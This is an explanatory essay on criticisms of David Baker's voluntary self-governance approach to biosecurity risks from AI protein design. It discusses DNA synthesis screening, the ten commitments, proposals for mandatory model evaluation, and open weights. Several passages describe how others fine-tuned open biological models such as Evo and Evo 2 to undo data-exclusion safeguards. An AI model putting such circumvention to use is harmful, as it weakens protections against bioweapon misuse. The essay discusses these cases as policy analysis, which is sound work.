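# Criticisms of David Baker's self-governance approach to the risks of AI protein design

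## What Baker and his colleagues proposed, and why

David Baker, a biochemist at the University of Washington in Seattle, won half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins that do not exist in nature. But software that can design a new vaccine might also help someone design something dangerous. For the software itself, Baker and his colleagues favour self-governance, in which researchers set and apply the rules for their own field without legal compulsion. They would put the main safeguard at a later stage, when a design becomes physical DNA. Critics reply that the researchers' promises are voluntary and vague and leave out AI models already free to download, and that checks on DNA orders will not catch everything.

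### From a design on a screen to a real protein

Proteins do most of the chemical work in living things. Each is a chain of amino acids, which generally come in 20 kinds, and the chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that gives the protein its function. Predicting that shape is hard because a chain of only 100 amino acids could in theory take at least 10⁴⁷ different shapes, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They have revealed proteins’ secrets through computing and artificial intelligence* (2024). In the late 1990s Baker's group wrote a program called Rosetta to predict the shape from the sequence. They later realised they could run it in reverse, entering a shape they wanted and getting back a sequence that ought to fold into it. This is called protein design, which means using a computer to find an amino-acid sequence that will fold into a protein with a wanted shape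 or function.

The early version of Rosetta assembled short fragments from a database of known structures, choosing ones that resembled parts of the target, then adjusted them using what chemists know about the energy of folded chains. A chain tends to settle into its lowest-energy shape, so the best candidates are sequences whose lowest-energy shape is the target, as Baker's team explain in *Unleashing the Power of Synthetic Proteins* in Nautilus.

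At this stage the protein is only text in a file. To make it, researchers translate the sequence into a gene, the stretch of DNA that encodes those amino acids in order. They have the DNA made, often by a company that synthesises it to order, and put it into bacteria, which build the protein. Then they test the protein. Baker's group did this with a protein they named Top7, which had 93 amino acids and a shape unknown in nature. X-ray images showed that its structure almost exactly matched their design, and they published the result in 2003.

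AI has made the first step much faster. Baker's Institute reported in 2023 that deep learning had improved the accuracy and speed of design tenfold or more for certain problems. The Institute's tools belong to a wider class of biological AI models, which learn from biological data such as protein or DNA sequences. A model stores what it learns in its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. An open model is one whose weights anyone can download. Researchers in this field have long shared their work. Baker, for example, released Rosetta's code, and a worldwide community continued to develop it.

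Baker told Ireland (2026), in *‘I think the only limit is our imagination’*, that his laboratory now designs practical solutions to problems in health, agriculture and materials science, and that the field is close to building protein machines that do predefined work at the atomic scale. But the calculations used to design proteins do not separate useful functions from harmful ones. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a 2025 National Academies report for the US Department of Defense, accepts that people could misuse tools built for good ends. More people now have access to these tools, and UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* mentions the worry that carelessness or malice could lead to dangerous products, including bioweapons.

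It is unclear how near that danger is. Researchers have used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the designs worked when the researchers built them. In Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, engineers say this experiment does not show that AI can design a pandemic virus. They point out that a digital sequence is several steps from a threat, since someone must still turn it into physical genetic material, assemble it correctly and test it under the right conditions. Each step is a chance to intervene, and Baker's approach puts the firmest control on one of them, the making of the DNA.

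### The Seattle summit and the *Science* editorial

Baker founded the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington in 2012 and directs it. On 25 October 2023, a week before the British government's AI Safety Summit, the Institute held its own summit. According to the Institute's *Results from our summit on responsible AI* (2023), the guests included protein designers, their funders, specialists in cybersecurity and DNA synthesis, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Ian Haydon, the Institute's head of communications, told GeekWire that the "explicit model" was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists drew up guidelines for the safe use of recombinant DNA, which is spliced together from different sources.

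The guests left with a plan to write voluntary guidelines. Their conversations also led to an editorial that Baker published in *Science* three months later with George Church, a Harvard geneticist. Church sits on the Institute for Protein Design's advisory board, according to the Institute's *David Baker and George Church call for enhanced controls on DNA synthesis* (2024).

Baker and Church (2024), in *Protein design meets biosecurity*, start from synthesis screening, in which DNA makers check what a customer is ordering and who the customer is. As part of this screening, members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body, voluntarily compare ordered sequences with a shared list of pathogen components. The comparison relies on resemblance, so it may miss a protein designed from scratch, which may resemble nothing in nature. This is an unusual argument for Baker to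 make, because it means that the success of his own field weakens the check.

Their remedy is to add synthesis logging, a protected record of every DNA sequence that anyone makes. Each synthesis machine would first have to run a cryptographic search of any new sequence for short exact matches, which ties the check to the hardware. The sequence would then go into a repository, encrypted where necessary to protect trade secrets. Under a policy of "selective revelation", investigators could query the repository only in exceptional circumstances and by criteria set in advance. If a new biological threat appeared anywhere in the world, they could trace its DNA to the source.

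Baker and Church give two reasons for thinking such a record would help, though it does not by itself stop anyone. The first is that people may be deterred if they know every sequence is recorded. The second is that biology is complicated enough that nobody is likely to produce a dangerous agent at the first attempt, so investigators could trace a threat while it was still being developed. The second reason holds only if the attempts are made on machines that keep records, so Baker and Church call for screening and logging to be standard across countries and to extend to benchtop synthesisers, which let a laboratory make its own DNA.

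Baker and Church proposed keeping a record of synthetic DNA sequences in a repository. Some press accounts wrongly describe this as putting "barcodes" on the DNA, but the molecule itself would carry no mark.

Baker and his colleagues would ideally have an international group, such as the industry consortium, lead the system and work with governments and non-governmental organisations. They also write that funders, publishers and policymakers should discourage "the use of biosecurity as an excuse to not share new methods and advances". Their editorial therefore combines tighter control over DNA with active opposition to secrecy about software, and that opposition is now in dispute.

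### The ten commitments

The voluntary guidelines appeared on 8 March 2024, at a conference of protein designers in Boston. *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024), by Carter, Curtis, Emerson and colleagues, sets them out and is also known as Responsible AI x Biodesign. Ten people prepared the text, including Haydon and Lynda Stuart, then the Institute's executive director, but not Baker. Baker hosted the summit and signed the statement. He also "helped shepherd the agreement", according to a *New York Times* report excerpted in OODA Loop's *Dozens of Top Scientists Sign Effort to Prevent A.I. Bioweapons*. It is therefore fair to call the statement part of his approach, though not all of its wording can fairly be attributed to him.

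Ten numbered commitments follow a preamble on values, and each comes with a list of possible ways to carry it out. In the first, signatories commit to working for the benefit of society and refraining from research "likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse". In the second, they commit to supporting the response to epidemics and other emergencies, for instance by helping to develop countermeasures quickly.

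The next two commitments concern DNA. Signatories will buy synthetic DNA only from providers that demonstrate industry-standard screening, and they will help improve that screening, for example by building AI tools that detect hazardous sequences better. The promise about purchases is the most concrete of the ten, since a laboratory either buys from such providers or does not. It rests on the same reasoning as the editorial, that a computationally designed protein cannot do harm until somebody physically produces it.

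Commitments five and six cover software. Signatories will continuously evaluate what their tools can do, try to find and reduce "all meaningful safety and security risks", and support better methods of evaluation. The suggested steps include pre-release evaluation, which means testing a model for dangerous abilities before sharing it. If a developer finds a meaningful risk and cannot resolve it, the drafters suggest limiting the release, for example through managed access, under which only vetted users can work with a model or with some of its functions. They still treat openness as the starting point. They state that the benefits of openly sharing scientific methods "strongly outweigh potential risks", and they warn, much as Baker and Church did, against overstating risks in order to limit open science.

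In the next three commitments, signatories promise to review the field's capabilities and risks at regular, secure meetings, report worrying research practices, and communicate both the benefits and the risks of their work. Reporting can mean going to the authorities about someone who intends to use protein design for harm or who breaks the law. Some of the meetings have taken place. When Rosetta Commons (2025), the community of scientists around Baker's original software, advised the US government on chemical and biological AI models, it drew on a biosecurity roundtable in Washington, a workshop in Copenhagen and a survey of its members. At a separate *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* in January 2025, protein designers met with biosecurity policy experts, who recommended further actions building on the commitments.

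The tenth commitment is to revise the other nine as needed and to pass them on to newcomers, students and trainees included.

Each signatory is to carry out the commitments in whatever ways are "appropriate for them". GeekWire reported that the organisers did not intend to enforce them. A signature does not bind the signer's university or company. Haydon called implementation "the next and most important step" and expected funders and publishers to help.

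Cosmic Log's *Scientists back AI principles for biomolecular design* (2024) reported more than 90 signatures on the day of the launch, and GeekWire soon reported more than 100. A week later, Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024) put the total at 154, from 28 countries. The latest published total, from 24 April 2025, is 186. The signers include the Nobel laureate Frances Arnold, Church, and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. No Google DeepMind researchers were among the early signers, but two are now on the statement's list. Only active developers of the technology may sign. Anyone else can join a separate list of supporters, which includes executives of DNA companies and prominent biosecurity specialists. Some of the statement's backers have also criticized it.

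### Why leave it to the researchers?

The signatories' first reason is that they believe the benefits of "current" AI tools in their field far outweigh the harm those tools might cause. Baker and Church could point to SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine that was the first medicine to come out of computational protein design, and they expected many more such products soon. If the tools also produce the countermeasures for the next pandemic, slowing them down would lead to deaths, which anyone proposing restrictions has to take into account. But the signatories limit their claim to current tools and allow that advances they anticipate may call for a new approach to risk. Their judgement therefore applies to the tools of 2024 and would need to be revisited as the tools improve.

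Few regulators have the specialist knowledge to judge whether a model's output would work in a laboratory, or whether it adds anything to what a malicious person could already do. The drafters therefore want evaluations to rely on scientists with expertise in the relevant field. Developers also decide what to build, long before there is a product to inspect.

Baker and Church add that protein design tools are "highly specialized", which should make their risks more straightforward to manage than those of AI in general. A chatbot will take a question on almost any subject, whereas a protein design model does a narrow job, and its developers have fewer kinds of misuse to consider. Haydon drew the practical conclusion in his comments to GeekWire: what works for large language models will not necessarily apply in chemistry or molecular biology. A broad law written with chatbots in mind could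 therefore burden vaccine designers without making anybody safer. Baker and Church feared something like this when they warned that overly restrictive AI regulation could hinder progress in the field. (Narrowness does not show that a tool is harmless, of course. It only makes the tool easier to examine.)

The argument that self-governance can move faster and reach further than legislation seems the hardest to dismiss. Protein designers work in dozens of countries, and no single legislature governs them all. Their community went from a summit to a published set of norms in under five months. Baker and Church expected the road to regulating AI to be "long and complicated". In June 2026 scientists and executives were still asking the US Congress to make DNA synthesis screening compulsory, so the prediction has held in at least that area.

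### Where Baker does want law

Baker's approach has never ruled out all regulation, so some of his disagreement with his critics is smaller than it may seem. "You then have to actually synthesize DNA", he told the *New York Times* in March 2024, "and that is the appropriate place to regulate." The voluntary statement that he and his colleagues signed includes a commitment on DNA purchases. Among the ways it lists to honour that commitment are supporting policies that require screening and making screening a condition of publication. Signatories also agree to follow the commitments on responsible AI development that their own governments enact.

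In June 2026 Baker signed an open letter with the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and several leaders of DNA synthesis companies. The letter appears in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that helped to organise it. The signers want Congress to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and for the machines that make it, with checks that customers are legitimate. They also want providers to keep records so that investigators can trace a threat that slips past screening, even where no single sequence would have raised concern. These ideas were already in the 2024 editorial, but Baker and Church then hoped that an industry consortium would lead. By 2026 Baker was asking for a legal duty on the companies that make DNA and synthesis machines. The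 proposals would not require developers of protein design models to test them before release or to hold them back.

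## The case that voluntary commitments are too weak and too vague

Baker's most direct critics want the law to cover design software as well as DNA synthesis. In *AI and biosecurity* (*Science*, August 2024), Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues call the statement a "crucial first step" but argue that governments should now require independent evaluation of the most advanced biological AI models before release.

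These critics are close to the field. Two of the ten, Anita Cicero and Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, had signed the statement as supporters. Three others had helped create Evo, an AI model trained on genomes.

### The argument for compulsory evaluation

Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that developers will assess their own models well enough. Academics are under pressure to publish quickly, and the people who build the models lack biosecurity expertise. There is also no standard way to evaluate the risk, so even a conscientious laboratory must devise its own test.

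The best evidence for the missing standard comes from Baker's own community, in the advice that four researchers associated with Rosetta Commons sent to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2024. Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations*, knew of no common method for evaluating these models. Nor did they know of any developer who had decided in advance what result would call for precautions. (Their comment is not an official position of Rosetta Commons, though its director, Jeffrey Gray, endorsed it.)

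The evidence on expertise is mixed. In a small survey by Curtis and colleagues, a majority of the roughly 54 respondents felt confident that they could evaluate the biosecurity risks of their own work. But when asked how they had done so, some described checks on individual proteins, such as predictions of toxicity, and nobody described assessing a model. Many respondents may have used these tools without ever building one. The pressure to publish is plausible, since a laboratory that spends months on testing may lose credit to one that does not, but neither group measured it.

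Bloomfield and colleagues then point to areas where scientists already accept formal oversight. Nobody relies on researchers' ethical agreements alone to protect study participants or to ensure that laboratories handle live Ebola virus safely. The US Food and Drug Administration requires the human trials behind a drug approval to meet ethical standards, and that rule applies to private companies as well as government-funded scientists.

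I think the comparison shows that outside review is a normal part of science, but it is a weaker argument about urgency.

 

An Ebola sample can infect someone today, whereas a protein designed on a computer has to be made in a laboratory before it can harm anyone. Bloomfield and colleagues want laws early, even though they expected that current models would not pose substantial risk, because the ingredients for more worrying models "may already exist or soon will". Scientists can already collect good data on what makes pathogens dangerous, and developers could train models on it.

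Their proposed law would start in the United States and give a federal agency authority over a narrow class of models. A model could qualify if its developers trained it with a very large amount of computing power (they suggest more than 10²⁶ operations) on very large quantities of biological data, or with less computing power on especially sensitive data that few people can obtain. Independent evaluators would test whether the model could help make a pathogen more dangerous, using harmless stand-ins where a direct test would itself be risky. If it could, the agency could restrict access to the model, though it would start from a presumption of openness. The rules would apply to both companies and universities.

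Bloomfield and colleagues checked author affiliations for 59 publications on biological models and found that 58% had at least one author in the United States. Of the 20 models that took the most computing to train, 18 had at least one US author. US law could therefore cover most of the largest models, at least for now, which partly answers the argument that no single legislature governs protein designers.

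Curtis and colleagues object to using computing power to measure danger. ProteinMPNN, a design tool that Baker worked on, outperforms many models that needed far more computing. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would probably miss much of what his community produces. President Biden's 2023 executive order introduced reporting requirements for biological models at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of that threshold (Rosetta Commons, 2025). The rule about sensitive data would cover some smaller models, but the proposal would still leave most protein design software to its developers.

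Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, argued in Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* that researchers must understand what biological models can do before governments regulate them. Cicero's answer was to listen to what developers expect of the next generation of models. Ouagrham-Gormley's objection seems stronger against restrictions than against compulsory evaluation, because evaluation is one way to find out what the models can do.

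Margaret Kosal, a biosecurity specialist at Georgia Tech, told Hunter (2024), in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, that American rules tend to be tied to federal funding and so fall mainly on universities, which are probably not the source of most risk. Bloomfield and colleagues would apply their rules regardless of funding, but this does not address Kosal's other worry, that officials who do not understand research may write rules that nobody can carry out.

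### Is the statement too vague?

A separate criticism is that the commitments are vague. *Toward Managing AI Bio Risk*, a news item from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, welcomes the pledge but calls the commitments "long on general principles and relatively short on concrete actions". This is a brief remark in a newsletter for AI practitioners, and no AI-safety commentator appears to have assessed the statement by name in more detail.

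The charge is easiest to test on commitment 5, in which signatories promise to evaluate their software and to reduce "meaningful" risks.

| | Commitment 5 | The law that Bloomfield and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | All of a signatory's protein design software | A narrow class of advanced biological models |
| Who judges? | The developer, ideally with help from scientific experts | Independent evaluators under a federal agency |
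| By what threshold? | "Meaningful" risk, with no level given | Thresholds that officials would set in advance |
| When? | Continuously, with testing before release as a suggested step | Before release |
| With what consequence? | The developer decides whether to fix the problem or limit release | The agency could impose safety measures |

The preamble partly clarifies the word "meaningful". Evaluators should ask what a release would add to existing risks, which is sensible. But two laboratories could agree on every test result for the same model, disagree about whether to release it, and both claim to have kept the promise.

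The commitments are also vague about when signatories must evaluate their models. The preamble speaks of a "duty" to assess risks before developers share their systems widely, but the numbered commitment lists testing before release as only one way a signatory "can" carry it out. Bloomfield and colleagues, who are sympathetic experts, still write that signatories committed to evaluating models before release. A busy laboratory could easily make the opposite mistake and read the commitment as weaker than it is.

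The statement provides for no audits or penalties, and signatories choose how to meet its commitments. Commitment 8, on reporting worrying research, comes closest to enforcement, but the drafters' examples of what to report do not include breaches of the other commitments.

The proposed law is not very precise about thresholds either. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest, for example, measuring the percentage of steps in a laboratory process that AI has automated, but they do not say what percentage would be too high. Unlike with voluntary commitments, however, somebody other than the developer would make the decision and could act on it. That makes weakness a more serious charge than vagueness, since better wording would do little about a careless developer, though it would help an honest one.

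Voluntary promises by AI companies have run into a similar problem. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examines 16 companies' promises to the US government. Apart from a commitment on public reporting, the promises gave the public no way to check what the companies had done. Meta, for example, said it had fulfilled a promise to share information by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits, but the researchers disagreed that this was enough. Protein designers promise to communicate the risks of their research, but not to report on how they have kept their other commitments.

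### Supporters who also want government rules

Mark Dybul, a global health specialist at Georgetown University, called the statement "a good start" and said he would sign it, but he also said that "we need government action and rules, and not just voluntary guidance". Callaway (2024) quoted him in *Nature*'s report on the launch, *Could AI-designed proteins be weaponized?*, and wrote that the researchers hoped to head off burdensome regulation as well as bioweapons. That is a journalist's description of their motives, although it fits Baker and Church's earlier worry about overly restrictive rules. If some signatories did hope the statement would replace a law, its lack of enforcement matters more.

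Raj Panjabi, formerly the White House's senior official for biosecurity, has since made a more specific proposal. His *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026) responds to a different voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Superintelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed in October 2026. The accord calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and board oversight, but Panjabi objects that companies still largely decide for themselves when a risk is serious enough to act on.

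He wants governments and developers to agree in advance on an observable trigger and the action that should follow it. In 2023 his team learned that H5N1 influenza had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. The team had already chosen sustained transmission between people as the trigger, so they checked the data for it, found no sign, and waited. Such a trigger guards against overreaction as well as delay, which should appeal to protein designers who worry that people will exaggerate the risks of their work.

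One of Panjabi's triggers is the moment when somebody orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA company or runs it through an automated laboratory, which bears directly on protein design. He pairs it with watermarking and tracing tools for biological design systems. Those tools would have to be in place before the trigger could work reliably, because without them investigators might not know that AI had produced the sequence. RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* summarises a workshop at which experts also recommended "if–then" thresholds, which would fill the gap that Curtis and colleagues found in developers' current practice.

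Inglesby, Cicero, Dybul and Panjabi are all listed as supporters of the statement, even though they think its commitments are insufficient. The length of the list is therefore weak evidence of how many experts would be content with self-governance alone. The disagreement is also narrower than it first appears, because none of the four wants protein designers to abandon their promises.

### Asilomar and the missing public

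A law would also involve people outside the profession, and some critics care about this more than about enforcement. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, considers the legacy of the 1975 Asilomar meeting, which the organisers of the Seattle summit took as their model. Hurlbut thinks the meeting's lasting influence has come less from its particular rules than from its approach, in which scientists govern themselves. That approach may secure public acquiescence and scientists' autonomy for a while, but Hurlbut argues that it has ultimately bred distrust.

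Hurlbut discusses Asilomar, but Krishnaswamy (2024), in *Dual-use dilemma*, directly compares it with the protein designers' statement. Individuals rather than organisations signed both documents. The Asilomar scientists could do little to alter the course of genetic engineering as it grew into a business for multinational corporations, and they did not foresee later techniques such as CRISPR gene editing. Krishnaswamy thinks the new signatories have likewise overlooked the political and economic forces that drive science. The article ends with the writer Prabir Purkayastha's call for people affected by scientific decisions to have a say in them.

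The drafters included some people who are not protein designers, such as Claudia Emerson, who works on ethics and policy at McMaster University, and Andrew Hebbeler of the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines. The signatories also promise to consult people with "diverse perspectives" and to inform the public. But a promise to consult people does not give them a vote, and nobody outside the field can hold a signatory to the text. Bloomfield and colleagues would also leave the technical decisions to experts, but under a law passed by elected representatives.

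### How the statement's organisers have responded

Baker is not known to have replied publicly to Bloomfield and colleagues, or to Dybul, Krishnaswamy or Panjabi. When Hunter asked him in early 2024 about his plan for synthesis logging, he referred the questions to Haydon, who restated the case for controls on DNA synthesis. Baker's colleagues have responded more fully.

Curtis and colleagues explain why a single test would not work for every biological model. An evaluator can check whether a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, because the request may reveal what the user wants, but a protein design tool receives sequences or coordinates, which do not reliably reveal the user's intent. The tools also do very different jobs, and an ability that looks alarming in one setting may be essential to a vaccine or a cancer treatment in another.

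They still see value in evaluation, but want evaluators to concentrate on the few models most likely to confer dangerous traits and to ask how much a new tool adds to what people could already do with existing methods. Government agencies could supply standard toolkits and expert advice before a project begins, and researchers could commit to an evaluation plan in advance. Funders could then favour applicants who do these things. This would give laboratories a financial reason to comply, which the statement does not, but only if funders and agencies adopt the idea.

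Like Bloomfield and colleagues, Curtis and colleagues would focus on a small number of high-consequence models and develop better tests with government help. The two groups differ over computing thresholds, and Curtis and colleagues put more weight on the harm that restrictions could do to research. Their comment does not propose giving an agency the power to stop a release.

The organisers held a workshop in Washington in January 2025 to help put the commitments into practice. According to Rosetta Commons' *Biodesign in Focus* (2025), its sessions covered regulatory challenges and implementation strategies. The resulting Recommended Actions appeared in *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* in June 2025, and five of their twelve authors had also helped to prepare the original statement. The actions focus on DNA screening that can handle AI designs, assessing the benefits and risks of design tools,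 and regular contact between scientists and policy specialists. These are useful priorities, but the scientists, policymakers and funders they are addressed to are free to ignore them.

More specific ideas exist outside the statement. Sarah Carter, another of its drafters, led *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit. The paper's options include leaving virus and toxin data out of training, and attaching a signed record of the design process to a sequence so that DNA companies can better judge a customer's intentions. The signatories could adopt such measures under their promise to revise the commitments as needed, but there is no sign so far of a revised version, and the text on the statement's website still carries its original date.

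### Have the signatories kept their promises?

Nobody appears to publish a record of compliance. The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* describes the standards as "creating obligations" to report worrying practices and to buy DNA from companies that screen, but gives no figures for either. The purchasing promise would be fairly easy to check from a laboratory's invoices.

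There is better evidence that the promises about meetings and education have been kept. Besthe workshops, Gray and Samuel Curtis, who both helped draft the statement, wrote biosecurity teaching material that Johns Hopkins University added to its undergraduate and graduate protein design courses. This is modest, but it is what the tenth commitment describes.

Curtis and colleagues found four teams that had tried to assess or reduce the risks of their models. Google DeepMind interviewed outside experts before it released AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures and interactions of proteins and other molecules. EvolutionaryScale removed some virus and toxin data from the open version of its protein model, ESM3, and measured how this affected performance. Evo's creators and a team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison also consulted experts and considered possible misuse.

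It is unclear how much the statement contributed to any of this. Evo's creators posted their paper in February 2024, before the statement appeared, and no DeepMind researchers were among the early signers. The statement is more likely to have influenced EvolutionaryScale, since one of its researchers signed. All four evaluations seem to have begun after the main training ended, and none involved laboratory tests, which would have been expensive and possibly dangerous. Wheeler (2025), in *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, concluded that nobody had publicly reported directly testing biological design tools for misuse potential.

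The closest thing to a register is the *Biosecurity Statements Repository* (Shiying. H and ptnhean, 2025), which collects roughly 10 to 20 examples of how developers publicly describe their biosecurity practices, from expert consultation to published test results. It does not track whether signatories have kept the ten commitments.

Testing methods are improving, but the risks they need to measure are changing too. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) measures how well large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can operate biological AI models. The researchers conclude that the leading language models can lower the barriers to protein design by finding information, choosing suitable tools and running them. In 2024, Curtis and colleagues judged from work with the older GPT-4 that language models were unlikely to make much difference to a knowledgeable or determined person,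 though the models might let more people use design tools. A developer who tests a protein design tool only with trained scientists could now miss part of the risk.

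## Whether openly released models are left uncovered

A developer who overlooks a risk can correct the mistake later if the model runs only on the developer's own computers, but with an open model, other people already hold copies. The statement does mention model weights, and it calls for limits on access to AI systems with "identified meaningful and unresolved risks". Bloomfield and colleagues quote that line in support of their own proposal.

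The dispute is about what happens when nobody has identified a risk. The signatories treat openness as the default, and the developer decides whether to withhold anything. A developer who does not look for risks will find none and can release the model. Scientists who never signed have made no commitment, nor have people who later download and modify a signatory's model.

### Why a release is permanent

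Once people have downloaded the file containing a model's weights, the developer cannot delete their copies, even if it takes down the original. A company that keeps the weights private and lets people use the model over the internet can still block a user, add a filter or withdraw the model.

Safeguards are also hard to keep in place once a model is open. A developer might leave data on dangerous viruses out of the training, for example, but anyone who has the weights can train the model further. Evo's creators left out viruses that infect humans, but within weeks of its release other scientists had adapted it to a harmless family of them. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, report that researchers also overcame this safeguard in Evo's successor, Evo 2, although the altered model showed only modest ability. Scientists are working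 on weights that resist such changes, but there may be technical limits to how secure an open model can be, according to *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a February 2026 survey by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development.

Scientists commonly adapt models that others have built. Of the 1,196 models in the survey, 253 were adaptations of an earlier one, and 58 of those built on a single family of protein models, ESM-2. Baker's Institute for Protein Design encourages the practice. In December 2025 it released RFdiffusion3, a protein design model, with its training code as well as its weights. In *RFdiffusion3 now available* (2025), the Institute calls the training code particularly significant because it lets scientists "incorporate new data, and extend what the model can do". Being able to retrain a model makes it useful to laboratories that could never have built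 it, but also allows users to remove its safeguards.

### How many models have safeguards?

In *AI Can Design New Proteins. It's Time to Build Real Biosecurity Guardrails*, a post on the website of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Yassif, Teran and Palmer compare biological AI models with the chatbots of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They write that the chatbots have usage policies, tests for dangerous abilities and continuing efforts to find weaknesses, while biological models have "almost no equivalent safeguards". They single out the openly available protein design tools that many researchers use. They do not name Baker, but his Institute made some of the most popular tools of this kind. Jaime Yassif is also on the statement's list of supporters.

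Counts of published models seem to support the critics. In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), Villalobos and Atanasov reported that fewer than 3% of more than 360 biological models had safeguards such as filtered training data or access controls, though the most capable models tended to have more safeguards. Epoch AI's larger survey covered models released since September 2024 and found documented safeguards for 3.2%. The leading general-purpose language models raise that figure, because nearly all of them have safeguards. Among the remaining models, it was 1.4%, or about 17 models. Only 2.5% of all the models surveyed had a documented risk assessment before release.

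These percentages are easy to misread because they leave out precautions that developers took but never wrote about. Epoch AI used language models to extract most of its information from published papers, and staff checked every safeguard the models found. More importantly, many biological models probably need no safeguard. A model that predicts whether an antibody will dissolve well, for example, is unlikely to help a terrorist. It would be more useful to know how many of the worrying models are open.

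RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 state-of-the-art tools. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning that the tool warrants case-by-case follow-up. Chan and colleagues report that 61.5% of the tools the assessors considered potentially dangerous were fully open source. This figure appears to refer to the Red tools, in which case it would be eight of the 13. They also report no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people could obtain it, whereas one would expect a correlation if developers had been holding back their riskiest work. However, the assessment seems to have covered tools released up to 2024, so many of them may predate the statement, and the result cannot show whether signatories kept their word.

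A regulator would probably struggle to keep track of all this. In *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, Moulange, Langenkamp and colleagues (2023) warned that rules written for large language models might work less well for biological tools, which need less computing power and are often released openly by their developers. Universities produce the vast majority of the models in Epoch AI's database. According to Curtis and colleagues, one effective model for predicting the effects of mutations can be trained on a typical laptop in minutes. Even the largest biology-specific training runs for which Epoch AI has figures used about 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the main threshold in the law that Bloomfield and colleagues propose.

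A supporter of self-governance could fairly reply that this is why the field needs norms, since scientists can pass them on to groups that no agency will ever inspect. But norms have limited reach too. The statement has 186 signatories, while Epoch AI found well over a thousand new models in less than 18 months.

### What open release has made possible

The case for openness is based on what researchers have done with open tools. The Institute for Protein Design made two of its most powerful tools completely open source: RFdiffusion, which generates protein structures, and ProteinMPNN, which finds sequences likely to fold into them. In the Institute's *David Baker on AI, open science, and building biotech startups*, Baker says that this led to much more collaboration and a burst of new design technologies around the world. When the Institute released RFdiffusion3, he said that letting researchers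 "from São Paulo to Nairobi" download the same code "multiplies the rate of discovery".

Baker is not a neutral source, but outside evidence supports at least part of this. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes a study that used RFdiffusion to design proteins that bind their targets about as tightly as the antibodies in existing medicines. Scientists have also adapted many models from earlier ones, which suggests that people do build on open work.

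Curtis and colleagues explain that if developers closed their models, other scientists could not reproduce published results and so could not properly check them. Letting scientists use a model through a website would help only partly, because some advances have required access to a model's internal workings. One group, for instance, designed new proteins by running AlphaFold's structure-prediction network in reverse. A small academic laboratory may also have no means of vetting users year after year. If the law required it to do so, the laboratory might not share its model at all.

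Some researchers also distrust the reasons developers give for secrecy. Google DeepMind withheld the weights of AlphaMissense, which predicts the effects of mutations in human proteins, citing potentially unsafe uses. Some members of the Rosetta Commons community doubted that this was the only reason. *Nature* later published the AlphaFold 3 paper without the model's code or weights. After scientists objected in an open letter, a DeepMind employee announced that the weights would follow within six months, which made people wonder why the company had withheld them.

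In the survey by Curtis and colleagues, most respondents did not find such justifications credible. But their views varied widely on whether safety could sometimes justify a restriction, and roughly half had seen at least one published article whose safety or security implications concerned them. As a group, they do not seem to oppose every limit. If anything, their distrust is a reason not to leave the decision to developers. A company with a commercial reason to withhold a model is a poor judge of whether it should, as is a laboratory that will gain citations by releasing one, while an independent evaluator would have neither incentive.

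### How dangerous are today's tools?

Open release would matter less if today's tools could do little harm. The National Academies' 2025 study, which Lynda Stuart co-chaired after helping to draft the statement, broadly supports the signatories' judgement about the tools of that time. It concluded that AI tools could help design relatively simple things such as single molecules, including toxins, but that no available tool could design a new virus from scratch.

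Researchers have since come closer by using Evo and Evo 2 to design viruses that infect bacteria. Chan and colleagues report that 16 of the designs were viable in the laboratory. The work does not overturn the National Academies' conclusion, because the designs started from a small, well-known virus, and later research suggests that the model succeeds only within a narrow range of known relatives. Nobody has published a study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that worked in laboratory tests. Chan and colleagues add that so far AI seems to help people much more with digital tasks than with physical ones, which still require laboratory skills that are difficult to learn from a screen.

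Still, the experiment changes the argument about open models. Evo's creators had consulted experts about misuse, but the original Evo's weights had been public for months before anyone showed that a model could produce a working viral genome. A pre-release evaluation can only test for abilities that someone has thought of, and developers can't withdraw an open model's weights if people discover other abilities later.

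The experiment is weaker evidence about protein design. Evo works on whole genomes, whereas RFdiffusion and related models design individual proteins, and a protein cannot spread from person to person by itself. The experts NTI consulted for its spring 2026 review saw steady refinement in the field rather than a fundamental shift. They noted that large biological models still predict the effects of viral mutations poorly.

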